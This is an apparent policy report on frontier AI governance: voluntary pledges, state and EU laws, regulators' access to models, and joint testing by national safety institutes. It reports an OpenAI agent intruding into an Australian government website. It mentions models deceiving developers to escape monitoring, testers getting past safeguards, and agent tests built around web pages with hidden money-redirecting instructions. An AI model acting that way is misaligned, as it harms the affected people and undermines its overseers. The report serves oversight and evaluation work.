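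Companies choose their own auditors, which makes it easy to choose a lenient one. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the signatories set no technical standard for what an auditor must test and designated no federal agency to supervise compliance. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the free choice of auditor as a strength, because companies can hire technical specialists without waiting for the government to license them.

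At first the accord had no timetable. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee is to meet to review compliance.

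Reports disagree about whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines", but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord itself as "nonbinding". According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House statement uses "agreed" for the date by which companies hire auditors but only "will aim" for the date by which the board committee meets. "Binding" is therefore too strong, and LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date.

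The dates still make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic can already name their evaluators, so the answers from Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia will show more about what the accord has changed.

### Who signed the Dumfries House Principles

King Charles hosted executives at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 for the launch of the ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published the principles after running the discussions that followed his September meeting with AI companies.

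News reports gave the companies several different roles:

- LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as "signatories" and refers to "the signing of the new principles", citing the BBC.
- Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), also citing the BBC, reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none formally signed.
- LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* has the companies agreeing to them.
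- Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as "developed with" the companies.
- WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press story, has their representatives "on hand" at publication.

The launch statement carried by IT-Online supports the more cautious versions. It describes confidential discussions among "leading voices from the AI sector" but does not say that any company signed. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies showed voluntary support by helping to draft the principles and attending the reception. On that evidence, the companies can accurately be called "participants" or "supporters" but not "signatories".

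Whether a company signed a text or only helped draft it matters when someone later accuses it of breaking its word. A signature shows that a person with authority accepted a particular text on a particular day, whereas a company that only helped with the drafting can say it argued against a clause and lost. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" in the discussions, but they were confidential, so outsiders cannot know who objected to what. Nvidia's position is especially unclear. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended in September but not in December, and had argued that safe deployment was each company's own responsibility and did not require a coordinated pause.

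The reported wording contains no promise of outside testing. Under that wording, developers should make AI "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and people must make the real decisions about killing, convicting or denying someone care or liberty. It also holds that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, which governments would have to reach. The National quotes the clause closest to a duty, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but nobody has said what share would be proportionate.

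The principles may still influence how people talk about AI, which is what Ditchley intended. A national institute could quote them when asking a company for access, but the company could refuse without contradicting anything in the reported text.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

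A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while its rivals continue, the most capable model may end up with a less careful company, and the pause will have made nobody safer. But competition also tempts companies to cut corners, so a promise to pause that lapses when a rival is close gives the least protection when the pressure to continue is greatest.

Anthropic had made the original promise voluntarily, and it withdrew that promise openly rather than secretly continuing work the promise prohibited. Employees, governments and others who had relied on it still lost the assurance it gave them.

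Anthropic's rewrite of its policy made a breach of the Seoul commitments possible but did not itself break them. The commitments have no exception for a company with a close competitor, so Anthropic would break them if it went ahead with a model whose risks exceeded its own threshold because a rival was about to catch up.

The rewrite still exposed a gap in the Seoul arrangement. A company can revise its framework and thresholds without anyone else's consent, so it could avoid a breach by raising a threshold before its next model reaches it. The Seoul signatories could have made this harder by requiring public notice of any weakening, or by applying the old thresholds to models already in training.

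Amodei has since called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such an agency would apply the same rule to Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the reason for dropping the promise.

### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government that its agent had intruded into a government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in September 2026.

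OpenAI had made two earlier promises about sharing safety information, but neither clearly covered this case. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised the American government that they would "work toward" sharing information about safety risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. That wording does not require any particular report. In Seoul, they agreed to share sensitive details about their safety work, as appropriate, with trusted actors, including their home governments, but Australia's government is not OpenAI's home government.

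The delay therefore broke no clear term of either pledge, though it fell well short of the openness both were meant to encourage. None of the companies had promised to tell a foreign government promptly if one of their systems broke into its computers. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach is a separate question.

The White House Accord, signed days or weeks after Albanese's disclosure, did not close this gap. It requires companies to prevent such access and fix the problems they find, but the quoted text does not require them to tell the victim. A company could detect an intrusion, repair the fault and inform its board committee without telling the foreign government, and still comply with the clauses on oversight and repair. The intrusion itself might break the clause on hacking, but only people who knew about it could complain.

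OpenAI made a more directly relevant promise in November, when it signed the Paris Call and committed to early warnings of serious incidents. Another delay of several months would be very hard to reconcile with that commitment, but a delay of a week might not be, because the Paris signatories set no time limit.

A useful incident pledge would name the people a company must tell, including the owner of any system its model enters, and set a deadline that runs from when the company first has good reason to suspect an intrusion. Companies need time to find out what happened, but they can send a one-sentence warning first and explain later. Early warnings could also help national institutes look for the same behaviour in other models while it was still new.

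### The case for pledges

Rishi Sunak gave the standard defence of pledges at the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, after developers agreed to outside testing. He said that legislation takes time and that governments need to know "exactly what you're legislating for", which the institute's tests could help them learn. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* also quotes him accepting that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually.

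The events of 2026 support his point about speed. OpenAI signed contracts with four groups of evaluators about nine weeks after Altman's promise. The White House and six companies set dates for their accord about nine weeks after signing it. Few legislatures could have passed a law on either subject in that time, let alone set up an authority to enforce it.

Companies can also update their pledges as the technology changes. National Law Review warns that a regulation specifying every technical safeguard could quickly become outdated, whereas a company can change its tests within days of discovering a new kind of attack. But a company can weaken a promise just as quickly, as Anthropic's rewrite shows. Flexibility is therefore a strong reason to leave test methods out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out the duty to test.

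Public promises may have some legal force even without a new law. As the Cato Institute points out, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. A breach would be much easier to show for a specific promise, such as hiring an independent auditor by 31 December, than for a promise to be "honest by design". The threat of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to make their promises vaguer.

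Pledges can serve as drafts of laws. The White House described the 2023 commitments as a step towards a legal regime for generative AI, and the signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Critics object that this lets companies write their own rules, and in the CNBC report they compare it to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. This is a real danger if lawmakers copy a pledge without changing it, because its omissions usually suit the companies.

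Lawmakers can instead copy what has worked in practice and fill the gaps that the incidents exposed. The agreement between Anthropic and METR already contains language that a law on independent evaluation would need, including a short list of what a company may remove from a report and a right for the evaluator to object publicly. If METR can publish useful findings on those terms without harming Anthropic's business, other developers will struggle to argue that such a rule is unworkable.

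## What the law requires that a pledge does not

Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned some of these promises into binding duties. Most of the laws require developers to publish plans and report accidents, but not to let outsiders test their models. Only the EU has given a public authority the power to demand access to a model.

### The laws side by side

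The European and Californian laws identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU applies its heaviest duties above 10²⁵ operations, and California's duties start at 10²⁶. For Illinois's SB 315, the table lists only the yearly independent audit, which the other American laws don't require.

| Law | Who is covered | Is outside testing required? | Who may demand access to a model | What must be reported | Maximum penalty | Start date |
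|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Not by the Act itself; the Code of Practice asks for it, with exceptions | The European Commission | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
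| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Nobody | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | Nobody | Auditors' registration; yearly reports by state-designated verifiers | Verifiers can lose their designation | SB 813 from 1 January 2027, with rules due by 1 January 2028 |
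| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Nobody | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Yes, an independent audit every year | Private auditors do the work | – | – | Audits from 2028 |

### What the American states require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company takes account of national and international standards, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The company still chooses its own thresholds, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks its own framework. If the company makes a material change to the framework,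 including one that weakens it, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies have a reason to put less in the framework that SB 53 requires, because the attorney general cannot enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that any lawyer would advise limiting a legal filing to what the statute asks for.

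SB 53 does not require companies to let outsiders test their models. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that they had no involvement. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour, although several violations would add up and a court case would bring bad publicity.

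California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agent's intrusion into an Australian government website. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even if the intrusion had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law would not have required the company to tell the Australian government.

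SB 53 does more for employees. It bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer in San Francisco therefore has some of the protection that a Canadian or Norwegian whistleblower channel could not give her.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. The audits will reveal more if the auditors test the models than if they only check the company's procedures.

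On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an early draft of the bill, described the standards as a minimum for AI audits under any state statute.

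SB 813 adds a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organisations. A state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can apply to join the group and the grounds for removing them. It must consider their technical expertise, methods and independence. A company may pay the verifier that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rule prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but it does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient verifier the following year.

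The last part of SB 813 states that the law does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law both a "landmark law" and a "voluntary flexible framework". The second description is more useful for understanding what developers must do. The law binds the agency, which must write the rules, and the verifiers that choose to apply.

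Earlier drafts offered developers legal protection for taking part. One would have given them a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage if a state-approved body had certified their model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This wording is better for victims but gives developers less reason to volunteer.

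### How the European Union can demand access to a model

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could do serious harm across the EU. Their providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models (including by trying to break the safeguards), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

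The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Suppose that independent experts on the Act's scientific panel warn it that a new model gives amateurs real help in making a nerve agent. The Commission could then take four steps:

1. It asks the provider for information. The request can cover the documents that the provider must keep and anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. The Commission has to give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe.
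2. It evaluates the model. It can do this when the provider's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, as in this example. After consulting a board of member states, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
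3. It requests corrective measures. The provider may have to meet a duty it has neglected, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. If the provider offers its own remedy during these discussions, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.
4. It imposes a fine. Grounds include breaking the Act's duties, refusing information or access, and ignoring a requested measure, provided that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and later appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

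The second step lets Europe test a model that its owner would prefer to withhold, a power the British institute lacks. That power is meant for investigations, however. The Act does not guarantee the Commission access to every new model a month before launch, or specify whether testers can insist on a version without safeguards. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to ask for such a version, but a company could contest the request.

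The Act also leaves out research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before most of these duties applied. The Commission would have had little basis for demanding Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, because the model was not on the European market.

### Working out the maximum fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million.

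A provider with €20 billion in turnover can therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with €300 million in turnover, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million. That is 5% of its turnover, a larger share than the bigger company's 3%.

These are upper limits. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. For the larger provider, €600 million is about 11 days of turnover. A company in a close race might accept that fine to avoid delaying a launch by several weeks, so the power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

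### Why companies sign a voluntary code under a binding law

The Act requires providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods but does not specify them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Until formal European standards are ready, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must convince the Commission that they comply in some other way.

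Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Companies that sign can still be fined, but the Commission has to take their commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

The code is more specific than most of the pledges developers have made elsewhere. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft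 and Mistral accepted these deadlines in Europe by signing the code. They have also signed the Paris Call, which has no incident deadlines.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, which a company can leave with no remaining duty to meet, the European code is backed by the Act. A company that leaves the code must still comply with the Act and loses the simplest way to prove that it does. Experts can also revise the code as tests improve without amending the Act, which partly addresses the worry that AI laws go out of date. The standards that may eventually replace the code raise questions about whose tests each country will accept.

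### Whether any law gives an institute access

None of these laws gives a national AI safety institute a right to test a model. The EU gives that power to the Commission, which is a regulator and a founding member of the institutes' Network. The Commission could appoint specialists from a national institute as its independent experts, but the institute would then work on the Commission's behalf and could not open a case itself. Confidentiality rules would also limit what the Commission could share with Britain or Canada.

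In California and New York, reports go to state bodies that do not specialise in testing AI, while Illinois relies on private auditors. Whatever these agencies and companies publish may help an institute decide what to test next, but the institute still has to ask the developer for the model.

A bill before the US Congress, named after Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the American centre a more definite role. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, licensed private verifiers would have to monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the centre at least twice a year. The government would set the standard. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

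The centre would thus have a legal right to findings, though not necessarily to the models. The article argues against paying the centre to run the tests because, it says, the tests don't exist yet. This is overstated, since the British and American institutes have been evaluating hacking and weapons skills for years, but few of their tests are settled enough to decide whether a company may sell a product. Private verifiers would also lack settled tests when they started work.

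### Where Britain and the US Congress stand

Britain had no frontier AI law in early December 2026, and its government had not announced a bill to create one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ending the institute's reliance on developers' goodwill would take legislation. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026), the measures Burnham announced on 30 November included a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under tougher rules. It might improve security at the data centres where models run, but it would not give anyone the power to test the models.

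Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI either. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under a Republican majority that followed President Trump's lead. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. According to *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, this result and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely. Trump could still veto one, and Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

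The most restrictive proposal is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Casar promoted it hours after Amodei's essay appeared, writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Such a ban would make testing more important, because someone would have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, ideally before they were finished.

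A federal law could also weaken the state laws already in force. In 2025 some politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI without replacing the state rules with federal ones. American lawyers call this policy preemption, and a broad version could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### The case for mandates

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblower accounts. The signatories include groups that often disagree about technology, such as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

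The letter acknowledges that the companies' recent voluntary steps are progress but points out that outsiders see only what the companies allow. This is its strongest point, because an institute can negotiate excellent terms with four developers and still learn nothing about a fifth that refuses to talk to it.

Amodei reached a similar conclusion from inside the industry. In June 2026 his company had already asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to let the government block dangerous ones, as Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, widened the plan to five principles:

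- Developers assess the risks of their models, including those they train and use only internally.
- Government agencies or licensed private bodies test the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
- The government can halt a model's training or use if its capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

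InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says Amodei's main argument for a law is that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments. Anthropic's own conduct supports this argument. The company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. It also plans to try a waiting period of its own, but competition limits what it will do alone, and the period will last only 14 days even though Amodei thinks 60 would be right.

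His second principle matters most to the institutes. Unlike the voluntary agreements, it would give a government tester the legal right to examine a model, but Congress could satisfy it by licensing private firms and leaving out the American centre.

thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that mandatory tests would have much effect. The big laboratories already test their models before release, he writes, and he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game. Legislators could meet part of this objection by stating what happens after a bad result. The EU has done so, since the Commission can order a model off the market. A law that requires a test and attaches no consequence to failing it would mainly produce paperwork.

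### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, is the best-known opponent of such laws. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes his August 2026 attack on a proposed body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted it would slow American companies until China overtook them.

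Anthropic has money at stake. It went public in November 2026, two weeks before Amodei's essay, in what The Business Times calls the biggest initial public offering in history. In September, Karpf (2026) had observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was leading the race he proposed to slow. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, likewise thinks that only the large laboratories can afford enough lawyers to live with such rules, so they will write the rules and shut out competitors.

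Revenue thresholds partly address the concern about regulatory capture. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small start-ups are exempt from them. The EU has no revenue test for its most demanding duties, and its maximum fine is never below €15 million, which is harder on a smaller company. Legislators worried about capture would copy California's threshold.

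Amodei's proposal also lacks two things that a company seeking protection would normally want. He opposes a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and he writes that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. The charge is stronger against other parts of his programme, such as his call for tougher action against "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Sacks said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Measures against distillation may be justified, but they would also protect Anthropic's sales, and Congress could pass a testing law without them.

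Many supporters of regulation share the suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is wrong to reject rules and that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. The ARI letter also insists that the government set the standards. Sacks agrees with these critics that companies should not write their own rules, but they differ on whether a government can write good ones.

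A more practical objection is that an agency with a small staff could hold up harmless products for months. The American centre, with its small budget and no permanent head, would be poorly suited to approving every frontier model. But the laws now in force do not require anyone's approval before a launch. A future law that required approval could give the agency a fixed number of weeks to decide, after which the company could launch unless a court intervened. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would avoid a single queue by licensing several verifiers.

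Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need a law to do it, as Bolt (2026) reported in September in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can act alone, as he argues. It also shows how little this achieves, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An American law would hold back all the American companies at once but would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei pairs his proposals with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

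Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei devotes pages to keeping AI under control and none to the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. Governments do misuse such powers, or at least use them for their own ends. The White House request that kept models from British testers was informal, and an agency with a legal power to halt releases could do more damage. A good statute would make the agency publish its reasons and let companies appeal quickly to a court. It would also give the agency's head a fixed term, so that a president who disliked a finding could not simply replace that person.

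For now, there is little political support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day in favour of limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but favouring limits in general falls short of agreeing to a bill.

### Whether a regulator would lose developers' candour

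People who value the institutes' present work raise a different objection. Developers give testers models without safeguards, discuss problems they only partly understand, and let testers read a model's reasoning. They may do so partly because an institute cannot punish them. If testers could fine developers, a company's lawyers would want to approve every email, and the institute might receive only what the law required.

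Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 suggests the worry is realistic, since a company writes more carefully for an enforcer than for itself. The British institute's founders made a similar judgement in 2023 when they said the institute would not be a regulator.

But companies have not been fully candid under voluntary arrangements either. OpenAI took months to tell Australia about an intrusion into a government website, and according to the ARI letter, companies have not been open about losing control of unreleased models. Developers share more when they want help with a fault than when the news would hurt them, and a legal duty is most useful in the second case. A law can also punish false statements without penalising honest disclosure. The EU can fine a company for misleading answers, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

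Governments can also separate testing from enforcement. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to discipline them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can discipline them, pays for the system and generally does not use the reports against the pilots who file them. Pilots still have to report accidents through official channels.

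Britain could divide the work in the same way. Parliament could let an existing regulator demand access to any frontier model on sale in the country and require prompt reports of serious incidents, while the AI Security Institute ran the tests and continued to advise developers in confidence. The regulator would need to know when a developer had refused the institute a model, but not about every weakness the institute had helped a developer find. The hardest clause to draft would cover faults too dangerous for the institute to keep confidential. Parliament would have to define that exception narrowly and tell developers about it in advance, because otherwise they would assume that anything they told the institute would reach the regulator.

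## How institutes in different countries make their tests comparable

A regulator that orders a model off the market because of a test, or a government that relies on a foreign institute's results, needs to know whether another competent tester would have reached the same conclusion. In late 2024, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points until they checked one another's code and found the cause.

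### Why two competent institutes get different results

The institutes may not have tested the same system. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may give one institute an earlier checkpoint than it gives another. Two hosting companies can also run the same model differently, for instance if only one compresses its parameters to save memory. The model's safeguards may be on in one test and off in another.

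Testers then choose the prompt (the instructions the model receives), the language, and whether the model may search the web or run code. They also limit how long it can work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In mid-2026 AISI, the British institute, reported that raising the usual limits changed the measured skill of AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

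The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 30%. One that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 83%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If an institute instead requires at least three successes in five attempts, it will report about 16%, and all three scores will be correct.

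A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but a human expert or a second AI model has to judge open-ended answers, and human and AI judges often disagree.

### The joint tests of 2024

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models. They published two joint evaluations that year, both of models they had examined before release. The first, on 19 November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1.

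*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a summary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that Anthropic's model, when given biology software, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Testers got past its safeguards in most cases with publicly available tricks. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the o1 model had unusual problems with reliability and tools. Tool problems make comparison harder, because a model that does poorly with one institute's software may do better with another's.

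The Network ran its first joint testing exercise in October and November 2024, just before its founding meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They deliberately used old public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), two of which were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones. They wanted to study the testing process and did not expect to learn anything new about Llama.

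*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer.

| Institute | Maths score | Reading test: worked examples in the prompt | Reading test: instructions | Reading score (F1) |
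|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% ± 0.6 | None | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The gap came from differences in how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write before it was cut off. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after the teams aligned these settings.

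A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American results. The published margins of error match one standard error on the benchmark's 1,319 questions, so the gap would be about twice its own standard error. Chance or a small, undetected difference in method could explain it.

The reading scores differ because the American team spent extra time improving its prompts, and its score came out almost ten points above the British one. Debugging could not have removed this difference. Which score is better depends on what the tester wants to know. An institute worried about weapons needs to know the most a model can do, so it should work as hard on its prompts as a determined criminal would. An institute that wants to know how well the model serves ordinary users should use plain prompts.

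Only the American institute ran the last benchmark, which covered 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help write such tests, and most members could provide such speakers.

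### Agents in nine languages

The second exercise, reported in 2025, dealt with testing chatbots across languages, as Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* announced. Participants suggested that human markers should work without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, since a marker who sees a verdict first may simply agree with it. The organisers of the third exercise put the verdicts in a separate file and used two AI judges instead of one.

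The International Network's third joint testing exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea took part. The United States was the only founding member that did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain led a separate set of hacking tests, which the EU's AI Office helped to run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

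To test for fraud and leaks, the organisers prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport, while others were innocent but contained a trap. An agent might have to post a file of tweets that included a password, or read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. The agents worked with imitation tools, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

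*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. The best scores in the earlier chatbot exercise reached about 99%. The organisers warn that this drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe, because the two exercises used different models and topics.

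The pass rates also count harmful behavior and incompetence together. An agent failed if it committed the fraud, but in the innocent tasks it also failed if it refused to help, and in some of them if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A low pass rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent did harm. Another institute would need the failures broken down by type before comparing them with its own results.

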